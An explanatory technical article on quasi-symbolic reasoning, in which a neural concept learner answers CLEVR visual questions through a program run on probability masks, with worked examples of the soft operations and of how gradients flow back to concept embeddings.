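# Quasi-symbolic reasoning: running logical programs on probabilities so that concepts can be learned

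## Why a program made of logic cannot be trained by gradients

Quasi-symbolic reasoning is a machine learning technique that joins a neural network, which recognises things, to a logical program, which reasons about them. The program keeps the steps a programmer would write, such as "find the red objects, then count them", but each step works on probabilities instead of true and false values. This allows the network to be trained from the program's answers. When an answer is wrong, the error can pass back through the steps and correct what the network treats as "red", even though nobody has labelled which objects are red.

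The usual setting is a question about a picture. Someone shows a computer a picture of a few coloured blocks and asks, "How many red cubes are there?" A short symbolic program, meaning a fixed sequence of discrete operations, answers the question:

`count(filter_cube(filter_red(scene())))`

The program runs from the inside out. `scene` returns all the objects, `filter_red` keeps the red ones, `filter_cube` keeps the cubes among those, and `count` returns how many remain. The executor, which is the component that runs the program, needs two things the program does not contain: a list of the objects in the scene with some information about each, and the meanings of "red" and "cube". The meaning of a word here is a test that determines, from the information about an object, whether the word applies. A concept is a property or relation named by such a word.

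A programmer can write `count` in one line, but it is much harder to write a rule for when a patch of pixels is a red cube, because the same red looks brown in shadow and nearly white under a lamp. Neural networks are good at recognizing such things, so it is natural to use a network for recognition and a program for reasoning, but problems arise where the two connect.

### How a neural network learns

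A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It might take the pixels of an object as input and output a score between 0 and 1 for "red". While the parameters are random, the score is useless. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores are good. To do this, it needs a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets further from the right one.

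Suppose an object is red, a label says so, and the network gives it a score of 0.30. The target is 1, and one common loss is the squared distance to the target: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If the score rises to 0.31, the loss falls to 0.4761. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in the score gives about −1.4, which is roughly the derivative of the loss at that point. The exact derivative, in the definition that Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, give, is the limit of this ratio as the change δ shrinks to nothing:

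$$f'(w) = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{f(w+\delta) - f(w)}{\delta}$$

A real network has millions of parameters, and the gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each of them. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly makes a small correction to each parameter: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma f'(w_t)$, where γ is a small positive step size. The minus sign moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter whose derivative is zero does not change.

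Most parameters affect the loss through many layers of calculation. The chain rule finds the overall effect by multiplying the effects of the individual steps. If a parameter $w$ changes a score $s$, and the score changes the loss $L$, then the effect of $w$ on $L$ is the effect of $s$ on $L$ times the effect of $w$ on $s$. Backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer, starting from the loss, and computes the derivatives for all the parameters in one sweep. Because the rule multiplies, a zero at any step makes the derivative zero for every parameter that affects the loss only through that step.

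### Where the gradient stops

The program sits between the network and the loss. For example, a scene might hold four objects: a well-lit red cube, a second red cube in shadow, a green cube and a red sphere. The right answer to "How many red cubes are there?" is 2. An exact (or hard) executor works on true and false, so each score must first be converted to one or the other. The obvious rule is to count an object as red when its score exceeds 0.5. If the network gets everything right except the cube in shadow, which scores 0.30 for "red", the executor drops that cube and returns 1.

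This time there is no label, only the correct answer, so the loss has to compare the program's answer with the correct one. The table shows the loss as the score of the shadowed cube rises.

| Score for "red" | Counts as red? | Answer | Loss, (answer − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.31 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.49 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 | 0 |

Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 moves it in the right direction but doesn't change the answer. The loss stays at 1, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent doesn't change any parameters. At the threshold of exactly 0.5, the derivative doesn't exist. Raising the score by 0.01 from there changes the answer by 1, a ratio of 100, and raising it by 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks.

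The chain rule shows which operation is to blame. Write $c$ for the count, $v$ for the verdict on the shadowed cube (0 or 1), $s$ for its score and $w$ for some parameter of the network:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{dL}{dc} \cdot \frac{dc}{dv} \cdot \frac{dv}{ds} \cdot \frac{ds}{dw}$$

The first factor is −2, which is negative because the count is too low. The second is 1 because the count is a sum of verdicts. The last depends on the network, but the third, the effect of the score on the verdict, is zero, so the whole product is zero.

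A different rule for reaching verdicts would not help. A system might call an object red when "red" has the highest score among the colours. As Blondel and Roulet point out, the result of picking the largest number is also constant between jumps, so its derivatives are zero except at ties, where they do not exist. Their analysis of if-else statements shows that derivatives pass through the numbers computed inside a branch but not through the condition that selects the branch. A program that counts red cubes uses the concept "red" only in such conditions.

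The perceptron, an early artificial neuron, output either 0 or 1, which made it hard to see how a network of them could learn. According to LibreTexts' *Sigmoid neurons*, the remedy was a neuron whose output changes only slightly when its weights change slightly. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, list thresholding, Boolean logic, indexing and sorting among the operations that still yield zero or undefined gradients in JAX and PyTorch, two widely used tools for automatic differentiation. They offer a library of softened replacements.

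With a single parameter, one could do without gradients by trying bigger changes to it, such as from 0.30 to 0.60, and seeing how the answer changes. But methods that evaluate only the loss, without derivatives, are limited to low-dimensional problems, and Blondel and Roulet put the practical limit at around ten dimensions. Methods that use derivatives scale to millions or billions.

### The CLEVR dataset

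Whether this matters in practice depends on the training data. Researchers developed both the exact and the quasi-symbolic executor on *CLEVR*, a collection of artificial images and questions that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to test visual reasoning. It has 100,000 rendered images and just under a million questions, about 853,000 of them distinct. Each image shows three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. The four spatial relations between objects are left, right, behind and in front.

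The questions range from simple counts to chains of relations. One asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object, which is itself to the left of a big sphere. Every question comes with a program. For "How many red things are there?" it is `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. The generator fills in one of 90 templates, uses an exact executor to run the resulting program on a complete and correct record of the scene, and stores the result as the answer.

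Johnson and colleagues worried about systems that get the right answer for the wrong reasons, and cite Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. They balanced the answers within each family of questions so that a system would gain little by guessing from the wording. A network given the questions but not the pictures got about 12.5% of the colour questions right, which is chance for eight colours.

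CLEVR is good for studying concept learning because each concept has a definite intended meaning and the dataset records the true attributes of every object. Even "behind" is defined geometrically, based on the camera's direction along the ground. A researcher can hide the attributes during training and use them afterwards to check what the network has learned. But CLEVR's scenes are not realistic, and Johnson and colleagues, who created the dataset, warn that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of this small world might do well on it and still fail on real scenes.

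### Pictures, questions and answers, but no labels

If someone labels the objects, the flat loss does no harm, because the loss can then compare each score directly with its target, as in the example with 0.49. The program plays no part in teaching the concepts. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (visual question answering; Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) trained its scene parser, the network that describes the picture, on 4,000 generated images labelled with the true colour, material, shape, size and position of every object. Its executor is a set of ordinary Python functions, one per operation, which pass each other lists of objects, single objects, attribute values, numbers and true-or-false values. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, so a program that runs exactly can evidently still answer well, but training the concepts this way requires labelled objects.

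Exact execution still allows some kinds of learning. Yi and colleagues also trained a question parser, which translates an English question into a program. They started it on 270 example programs, then let it improve by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the executor returned the right answer. This procedure needs no gradient through the executor, but it only taught the system which program to run, not what concepts like "red" look like.

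Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, set a harder problem: learn the concepts from pictures, questions and answers alone. No object carries a label for its colour, shape, size or material. For a scene $S$, a program $P$ and a correct answer $A$, training looks for the perception parameters Θ that make this probability as large as possible:

$$\Pr[A = \text{Executor}(\text{Perception}(S; \Theta), P)]$$

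An exact executor running on hard verdicts answers each question either right or wrong, so the quantity is either 1 or 0. As Θ changes, the quantity follows the same staircase shape as the loss in the table.

An answer also carries much less information than a set of labels. If a scene has ten objects and the answer to "How many red things are there?" is 3, any of 120 sets of three objects could be the red ones. One picture cannot settle which set is right, but many together might, because a mistaken concept of "red" that happens to give 3 here will usually give a wrong number elsewhere. The learner can use these wrong numbers only if each one leads to a useful correction of the concept, and the exact executor does not provide that correction.

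"No labels" needs some qualification, because Mao and colleagues found the objects with a detector already trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with a box around each object. The network that extracts visual features was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and hand-written rules picked out the words in a question that name concepts. So the learner starts with a fair idea of where the objects are and which words matter, and has to learn which objects each word fits.

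### Where the term comes from

Mao and colleagues called their executor "quasi-symbolic" to contrast it with that of Yi and colleagues, which they described as "purely symbolic". Four people are authors of both papers, and the newer system reads as a revision of the older one with the labels removed. It keeps the discrete sequence of operations, but the values passed between them become numbers between 0 and 1.

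The paper uses the term "quasi-symbolic" loosely. It also calls the executor "symbolic and deterministic", and a table comparing the two systems lists both under symbolic execution. The project page at MIT CSAIL describes a symbolic program executor under a heading for a "quasi-symbolic reasoning module". These descriptions are consistent if "symbolic" refers to the steps and "quasi" to the values. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, for a style of prompting in which a language model writes out its reasoning partly in symbols and partly in ordinary language.

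Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021), computer engineers who were measuring how such systems use hardware, explain more explicitly in *Neuro-Symbolic AI* why the soft form is useful. They say that a true symbolic model performs logical operations on data, whereas the quasi-symbolic executor uses probabilistic operations to approximate those that have no useful derivative. They describe its output as a list with one probability per object. This has two benefits, according to the paper. It allows several correct answers, so the system can handle more complex questions. It also makes the symbolic step "fully reversible", which they say allows backpropagation and so lets the system learn concepts without explicit labels. They contrast this with a related system for questions about videos, whose exact executor cannot pass the error back, so its concepts have to be learned through supervised training.

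The sections below test the first reason against what an exact executor can already do with sets of objects, and the second against what backpropagation requires.

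## Running a program on probabilities instead of truth values

The quasi-symbolic executor of Mao and colleagues replaces an exact executor's list of the objects in a set with an object mask, which gives the probability that each object in the scene belongs to the set. In a scene with four objects, the exact set "objects 1 and 3" might become (0.95, 0.10, 0.80, 0.05).

Once sets are masks, every operation needs a new rule, because "keep the red ones" has no obvious meaning for an object that is 60% likely to be red. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, divide the executor into two parts. One computes the probability that an object matches a concept, such as the 60% above. The other consists of fixed functions that combine these probabilities according to the program.

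### From an object's features to a probability

A neural network turns the part of the picture containing each detected object into a long list of numbers, the object's features. The concept learner adds features of the whole picture, because some properties, such as being large or on the left, depend on comparison with the other things in view.

These features mix colour, shape, size and material. To separate them, the concept learner uses a learned function for each attribute, called an attribute operator, that takes an object's features and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for that attribute alone. Each object therefore has a colour vector, a shape vector and so on. The word "red" also has a vector, called its concept embedding, in the same space as the colour vectors. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the operators.

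To judge whether an object is red, the executor compares the object's colour vector with the embedding of "red". The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. (Mao and colleagues write "cosine distance", but a larger value means a better match.) A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, then turns the similarity into a probability:

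$$\Pr[\text{object } i \text{ is red}] = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\langle u^{\text{color}}(o_i),\, v^{\text{red}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $o_i$ stands for the object's features, $u^{\text{color}}$ for the colour operator, $v^{\text{red}}$ for the embedding of "red" and the angle brackets for cosine similarity. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is 0.5, and τ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. With the illustrative values γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.72 gives a probability of 0.90, a similarity of 0.54 gives 0.60, and a similarity of 0.28 gives 0.10. The main text of the 2019 paper puts the division by τ outside the sigmoid, which with these constants would give values as high as 6.2, and these can't be probabilities. The appendix puts it inside, as in the formula above.

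This version of the formula takes for granted that "red" is a colour. The full version also has a weight $b_a^{\text{red}}$ for each attribute $a$, which represents how far "red" belongs to that attribute. The weights add up to 1. Write $z_a$ for the fraction inside the sigmoid above, computed with the operator for attribute $a$ in place of the colour operator. The probability is then:

$$\Pr[\text{object } i \text{ is red}] = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{a} b_a^{\text{red}} z_a\right)$$

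The two formulas agree if all the weight is on colour, but if some of it is on shape, the object's shape affects whether the object counts as red.

Relations work similarly, except that the executor joins the features of two objects and compares the pair with the embedding of "left". For $n$ objects, this produces an $n \times n$ table whose entry $(i, j)$ is the probability that object $i$ is to the left of object $j$.

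The soft executor needs no embedding for "has the same colour as", because it can compare the two objects' colour vectors directly. To check whether two objects have the same shape, the exact executor of Yi and colleagues looks up the name of each object's shape, say "sphere" and "cube", and checks whether the names match. The soft executor doesn't use names, so it could recognise two objects as the same colour without a good embedding for that colour's name.

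The operations that combine these probabilities don't depend on how the probabilities were computed, and later systems have replaced the perception component. *FALCON* (2022) keeps the masks but computes the probability of a concept from boxes, cones or hyperplanes in the embedding space, and treats "has the same colour" as an ordinary relation. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021) builds an executor for real images that uses the cosine similarity directly as the likelihood that an object fits a word.

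### A small scene

Suppose a picture shows three objects and the perception part has produced these probabilities:

| Object | Red | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A red cube | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2. A reddish cylinder | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3. A green cube | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The program for "How many red cubes are there?" starts with `scene`, which returns the mask (1, 1, 1) because every object is certainly in the scene. Filtering by "red" takes the smaller of each object's current mask value and its probability of being red, which gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.1). Filtering the result by "cube" gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), because objects 1 and 2 are limited by their shape and object 3 by its colour. `count` adds up the mask and returns 1.2. The program for "Is there a red cube?" ends in `exist` instead, which returns the largest entry, 0.8.

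An exact executor that thresholds at 0.5 classifies objects 1 and 2 as red and objects 1 and 3 as cubes. Only object 1 is in both sets, so the answer is one red cube.

The count of 1.2 red cubes is an expected count, the average over many scenes that look like this one, provided the entries of the mask are right. Rounding it gives the exact executor's answer here, but small probabilities can add up to a different one. If ten objects each have a 0.1 chance of being red, the soft count is 1, while thresholding gives 0.

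### The table of operations

The table below compares the soft rules of Mao and colleagues with what an exact executor does. In it, $m$ and $m'$ are masks, and $n$ and $n'$ are their sums. The probability that object $i$ fits concept $c$ is $p_i(c)$. $R_{ji}$ is the probability that object $i$ stands in some relation to object $j$, for example to its left, and $S_{ji}$ is the probability that the two share some attribute. The vectors $r$ and $r'$ each represent a single object.

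| Operation | Exact executor | Soft executor |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | all objects | $1$ for every object |
| Filter by $c$ | members that fit $c$ | $\min(m_i,\, p_i(c))$ |
| Intersection | objects in both sets | $\min(m_i,\, m'_i)$ |
| Union | objects in either set | $\max(m_i,\, m'_i)$ |
| Exist | whether there is a member | $\max_i m_i$ |
| Count | number of members | $\sum_i m_i$ |
| Unique | the only member | $\text{softmax}(\sigma^{-1}(m))_i$ |
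| Relate | objects left of a given one | $\sum_j r_j R_{ji}$ |
| Same-attribute relate | other objects of the same colour | $\sum_j r_j S_{ji}$ |
| Query | the object's colour | $\sum_i r_i\, p_i(c) / \sum_{c'} p_i(c')$ |
| Same-attribute query | whether two objects match | $\sum_i \sum_j r_i r'_j S_{ji}$ |
| Fewer | whether $n < n'$ | $\sigma((n' - n - 1 + \gamma_c)/\tau_c)$ |
| More | whether $n > n'$ | $\sigma((n - n' - 1 + \gamma_c)/\tau_c)$ |
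| Equal | whether $n = n'$ | $\sigma((-\lvert n - n' \rvert + \gamma_c)/(\gamma_c \tau_c))$ |

The constants in the last three rows are $\gamma_c = 0.5$ and $\tau_c = 0.25$. The Query row shows the probability that the answer is $c$, and $c'$ runs over the values of the queried attribute. The row omits the weights $b$, which make no difference when every concept belongs to one attribute.

Filter and Intersection are the same rule, because filtering by "cube" means intersecting with the set of all cubes. For the union "things that are red or cubes", the three objects get probabilities of (0.9, 0.6, 0.9), and an exact executor would return all three.

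### One object or several

"What is the red cube made of?" makes sense only if there is exactly one red cube. Johnson and colleagues wrote their generator to avoid ill-posed questions, so in CLEVR a phrase like "the red cube" always refers to one object. In an exact executor, the `unique` operation takes that object out of its one-item list. The soft executor has to turn a mask into a vector $r$ whose entries add up to 1, where each entry is the probability that the question refers to the corresponding object.

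It does this in two steps. It first applies the logit, $\sigma^{-1}(x) = \log(x/(1-x))$, which is the inverse of the sigmoid, to every entry. It then applies softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total. Raising $e$ to a logit gives the odds, $x/(1-x)$, so the two steps together divide each object's odds by the sum of the odds. For the mask (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), the odds are 4, 0.43 and 0.11, which add up to 4.54, so the result is about (0.88, 0.09, 0.02).

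These numbers have an exact meaning if the objects' memberships are independent. The probability that object 1 is the only red cube is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the probability that there is exactly one red cube is 0.572. The entry for object 1 is the ratio of the two, 0.88, which is the probability that object 1 is the red cube given that there is exactly one.

A mask and a single-object vector are easy to confuse because both are lists with one number per object. The mask for "cube" is (0.8, 0.3, 0.9). Its entries add up to 2, and two of them can be high because objects 1 and 3 can both be cubes. In a single-object vector, two sizeable entries mean that there are two candidates for the one object being referred to. Converting the cube mask to a single-object vector gives about (0.30, 0.03, 0.67), which represents one cube, probably object 3.

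The advantage of a mask over an exact executor's list is that it records how probable each member is. Susskind and colleagues saw the first benefit of masks as allowing several correct answers, since several entries can be near 1, but a list can also have several members. In one of Yi and colleagues' worked examples, a step that looks for objects the same size as a cylinder returns objects 1 and 4. Johnson and colleagues even ran some of their programs with a changed `unique` that passes on the whole set, so that a query about colour could return both "brown" and "gray". The user sees one answer rather than the mask, because every CLEVR question ends in a query, a count, a comparison or a yes-or-no test.

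The conversion also hides some mistakes. If the network finds no red cube and the mask is (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), softmax gives each object a probability of one third, and the program continues as though a red cube existed. The warning sign was the mask's low sum, 0.03, which softmax removes. Yi and colleagues' executor raises an error flag when a step receives the wrong type of input, and the system then picks an answer at random. Mao and colleagues report that their system can also detect ambiguous or invalid programs, but it can't do so from the converted vector alone.

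### Questions about one object

With a single-object vector in hand, the executor can answer "What is the red cube made of?" Suppose the probabilities for metal are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and those for rubber are (0.3, 0.8, 0.6). Each concept has its own sigmoid, so an object's probabilities for metal and rubber need not add up to 1, and for object 1 they add up to 1.2. Query first rescales them for each object, which makes object 1 metal with probability 0.75, object 2 with 0.2 and object 3 with 0.4. It then averages these, weighting each object by its entry in $r$:

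$$0.88 \times 0.75 + 0.09 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.4 \approx 0.69$$

So the answer is "metal" with probability 0.69 and "rubber" with 0.31. An exact executor would look at object 1 alone and return "metal".

Relate is also a weighted average. Say the objects stand in the order 2, 1, 3 from left to right, and the network is 90% sure of each pair. Object 2 is to the left of the red cube with probability 0.9 if the red cube is object 1 or object 3, and with probability 0 if it is object 2 itself. Weighting these cases by 0.88 for object 1, 0.02 for object 3 and 0.09 for object 2 gives a probability of 0.82 that object 2 is to the left of the red cube. The full mask is about (0.03, 0.82, 0.10).

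The weights must add up to 1. Without the conversion, the cube mask (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) would give object 2 a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.53, which is not a probability. Relate needs a single object because the sum counts each possible reference separately, so two cubes that are both present would count twice.

### What happens when nothing is uncertain

A fair extension of the exact rules should give the exact answers when every probability is 0 or 1, and most of the soft rules do. The minimum of two such numbers is 1 only if both are 1, which is ordinary "and". The maximum is ordinary "or", and adding up zeros and ones counts the ones. When a vector has a single 1, Relate and Query read off the entries for the object it marks. The exceptions are `unique`, the search for objects with the same attribute, and the three comparisons of counts.

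The formula for `unique` is undefined when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, because the logit is infinite there. This difficulty is only formal. A sigmoid never quite reaches either value, and as the mask approaches a single 1 among zeros, the converted vector does too. Mao and colleagues store probabilities as logarithms to keep the arithmetic stable.

The same-attribute search has a more substantial problem. An object's colour vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so the rule as printed includes the object among the things that share its colour, while the exact executor leaves it out. In Yi and colleagues' example, the search for objects the same size as the large cylinder returns only the two large spheres. For "How many things are the same size as the cylinder?", the exact executor would return 2 and the printed soft rule about 3. An implementation can fix this by setting the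 entries that compare an object with itself to zero.

The comparisons never return exactly 0 or 1, because each ends in a sigmoid. For whole-number counts, they give these values:

| Second count minus first | "Fewer in the first set" | "Equal" | "More in the first set" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.998 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

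The soft executor gives a value of only 0.88 to the true statement that three objects are fewer than four. The switch from "no" to "yes" happens at a difference of 0.5, halfway between equal and one more, so a difference of 1 is not far past it. Thresholding the values in the table at 0.5 still recovers all the exact answers. But the values are scores rather than probabilities, because exactly one of "fewer", "equal" and "more" must be true, yet the three values add up to 1.22 when the counts are equal. A smaller $\tau_c$ would push 0.88 closer to 1, but it would also make the curve flatter away from the switch, which matters for training. Mao and colleagues note that one can replace all the soft operations with exact ones after training.

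On the three-object scene, the expected counts are 1.6 red things and 2.0 cubes. The soft executor gives 0.69 for "equal", 0.40 for "fewer red things than cubes" and 0.03 for "more". The exact executor finds two of each, so the two executors agree here, though less strongly than the table might suggest.

### Minimum or multiplication

*Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the concept learner as its executor but describes the filter as multiplying the mask by the concept's probabilities, whereas the table in the 2019 paper takes the minimum of the two. Both rules give the same result when all values are zero or one. On the example scene, multiplication gives (0.72, 0.18, 0.09) for "red cube" instead of (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), and the count drops from 1.2 to 0.99. If we also replace the maximum in `exist` with the matching rule for independent events, one minus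 the probability that every object is outside the set, `exist` returns 1 − 0.28 × 0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.79.

These answers are close to the earlier ones, but the rules' results differ more in longer programs. If an object passes each of five filters with probability 0.9, taking the minimum gives 0.9 and multiplying gives 0.59. Filtering by "red" a second time changes nothing under the minimum, but multiplication lowers 0.9 to 0.81, as though the second check were new evidence.

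Multiplication also suits the way the 2022 system's parser saves computation. The parser considers several readings of a phrase at once and averages their masks before the next operation. This is exact only if averaging before filtering gives the same result as filtering before averaging. The paper states that filtering has this property. Suppose two equally likely readings give an object 0.2 and 1.0, and the object has a 0.6 chance of being red. With multiplication, both orders give 0.36. With the minimum, filtering first gives an average of 0.4 and averaging first gives 0.6. The paper adds that quantifiers, such as "there exists", lack this property, so averaging first gives only an approximation for them.

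The choice between these rules also affects which concepts training can correct after a wrong answer. A later section covers a family of alternative rules.

### What a mask leaves out

The probabilities of "red" and "cube" do not determine the probability of "red and a cube", so neither rule can be right in every case. Object 1 has a 0.1 chance of not being red and a 0.2 chance of not being a cube. If it is never both non-red and non-cube, the chance that it is a red cube is 0.7. If it is red whenever it is a cube, the chance is 0.8. The minimum always gives the top of this range. Multiplication gives 0.72, which is right if colour and shape are independent. For object 2 the range is wider, from 0 to 0.3.

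The same gap opens up between objects. Take a mask of (0.5, 0.5) for "red" in a scene with two objects. It fits at least three different states of affairs:

| Situation | Expected count | Chance that at least one is red | Chance that exactly one is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is red, but it is unclear which | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each is red or not independently | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both are red or neither is | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
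| *What the soft executor computes* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from comparing the mask with a set that certainly has one member. Count is right in all three situations, because expected values add up whether or not the objects are related. Exist returns 0.5, which is right only if both objects are red or neither is. The comparison returns 0.98, which is nearly right only if exactly one of them is red, so no single situation fits both answers.

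A mask like this can arise in the middle of an ordinary program. Suppose a scene contains a red block, a blue block, a red sphere and a blue sphere. Exactly one of the blocks is a cube, but the network can't tell which and gives each a probability of 0.5. The answer to "Is anything else the same colour as the cube?" is yes either way. The soft executor first converts its mask into a single-object vector, which has 0.5 for each block and correctly represents one cube in an unknown place. It then looks for objects of the same colour and gives each sphere a probability of 0.5. This step loses the information that exactly one of the spheres must match. `exist` takes the larger of the two numbers and returns 0.5, when the correct probability is 1.

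The executor could avoid the mistake by running the rest of the program separately for each possible cube and averaging the answers. That requires keeping track of combinations of objects. The largest CLEVR scenes have ten objects, so a full description would need a probability for each of 1,024 possible sets, while a mask has ten numbers.

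## How the error in an answer reaches a concept

On its way back through the program, backpropagation needs the local derivatives of each operation, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, give the general rule. If $\bar v_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to some intermediate value $v_i$, then

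$$\bar v_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial v_i}\,\bar v_j$$

where the sum runs over the operations $f_j$ that take $v_i$ as an input. This is the chain rule again, with a sum because a program can use the same number in several places. The scene with three objects has only six scores, three for "red" and three for "cube", so it is small enough to follow one error all the way back by hand.

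### A yes-or-no question

Suppose the question is "Is there a red cube?" and the right answer is yes. The soft executor's answer was 0.8, the largest entry of the mask (0.8, 0.3, 0.1). Training should make the probability of the right answer as large as possible, so a natural loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Its derivative with respect to the answer is −1/0.8 = −1.25. (Mao and colleagues write their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the correct answer as the first distribution, it reduces to this logarithm. In the order they print, it would be infinite unless the executor was already certain.)

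The next step back is `exist`, which takes the maximum of the mask entries. Raising the 0.8 slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, while raising the 0.3 or the 0.1 slightly leaves it unchanged. The whole −1.25 therefore goes to the first object's mask entry. That entry is the smaller of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "cube", so a slightly higher "red" score would not change it, and the −1.25 passes to the "cube" score. The other five scores, including every score for "red", get a derivative of zero, so the network learns nothing about "red" from this question about a red cube.

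Object 3, the green cube, gets no correction either. The answer would rise to 0.9 if the object were certainly red, but a small increase from 0.10 to 0.11 does not change the maximum.

With the rules for independent events, the answer was 1 − 0.28 × 0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.791. All six scores now affect it. Raising object 1's "red" score by a small amount raises the product of its two scores by 0.8 times that amount, and the answer by 0.8 × 0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.60 times that amount. The loss changes by −1/0.791 ≈ −1.26 times the change in the answer.

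| Score | Value | Effect on the answer (products) | Effect on the loss (products) | Effect on the loss (min and max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, red | 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Object 1, cube | 0.8 | 0.67 | −0.85 | −1.25 |
| Object 2, red | 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Object 2, cube | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Object 3, red | 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Object 3, cube | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |

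A negative number means that gradient descent will raise the score. Most of the correction goes to the real red cube, but some of it would make the green cube, object 3, count as redder. The calculation is still correct, because "yes" is compatible with any of the three objects being a red cube, and object 3 is already very likely to be a cube. Only other questions can show that it isn't red.

### Counts and questions about one object

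For "How many red cubes are there?" the right answer is 1 and the soft count, using the minimum, is 1.2. With the squared loss from the earlier counting example, the loss is 0.04 and its derivative with respect to the count is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The count is a sum, which changes by the same amount as any of its terms, so the derivative for each object's mask entry is also 0.4. The minimum passes this derivative to the smaller of each object's two scores, which is "cube" for objects 1 and 2 and "red" for object 3.

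Gradient descent lowers all three scores because the total was too high and doesn't show which object was responsible. This is right for the cylinder's "cube" score and the green cube's "red" score, but wrong for object 1, which is a red cube. Multiplication gives a count of 0.99 on the same scene, so the derivative of the loss is only −0.02 and there is almost nothing to correct.

Masks have an advantage over an exact executor's list when a model is trained on counting. Training on one wrong count made with a mask corrects at least one score for every object in the scene, including objects that an exact executor would have left out of its list.

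Questions about a single object give corrections in both directions. For "What is the red cube made of?" the executor turned the mask into the single-object vector (0.88, 0.09, 0.02) and gave "metal" a probability of 0.69. Suppose metal is right. The three objects are metal with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.4, so only object 1 is above the weighted average of 0.69. If the mask entries are written as logits (the inputs to the sigmoid), the derivatives of the answer's log-probability are about +0.077 for object 1, −0.067 for object 2 and −0.010 for object 3. These corrections go to the same three scores as before, so training on a question about material makes the cylinder less likely to be classified as a cube.

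### How the meaning of "red" changes

The gradient passes from a score through the sigmoid to the cosine similarity behind it. A score $p$ changes with similarity at a rate of $p(1-p)/τ$, where τ is the scaling constant. With the illustrative τ = 0.1, the rate for object 1's score of 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.9. Under the product rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to that similarity is therefore −0.75 × 0.9 ≈ −0.68.

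The slope is nearly zero when a score is close to 0 or 1, which could be a problem when a network is confident and wrong. The logarithm in the loss can make up for this. If a yes-or-no answer depends on one score $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, and multiplying it by the slope, $p(1-p)$, leaves $1-p$. A score of 0.001 that should have been 1 therefore gets nearly the largest possible correction. The squared loss on a count has no $1/p$ factor, so a score of 0.001 hardly moves.

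The last step is the similarity itself. Write $\hat u$ for the object's colour vector scaled to length 1, $v$ for the embedding of "red", $\hat v$ for the same embedding scaled to length 1, and $s$ for their cosine similarity. Then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} = \frac{\hat u - s\,\hat v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the part of the object's colour vector perpendicular to the embedding of "red". Lengthening that embedding would not change the angle between the two vectors, so the gradient has no component along the embedding. Gradient descent turns the embedding towards the object's colour when the score should rise and away from it when the score should fall.

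Object 1's similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. With an embedding of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, the correction from this object alone turns "red" by 2.7 degrees towards the object's colour and raises object 1's score from 0.90 to about 0.925. The other two objects also contribute. Before multiplication by the step size, object 1's contribution has length 0.47, the reddish cylinder's 0.20 and the green cube's 0.23, so the green cube influences "red" slightly more here than the cylinder does. Over many pictures these stray contributions should largely cancel, because the other objects in a scene with a red cube come in all colours.

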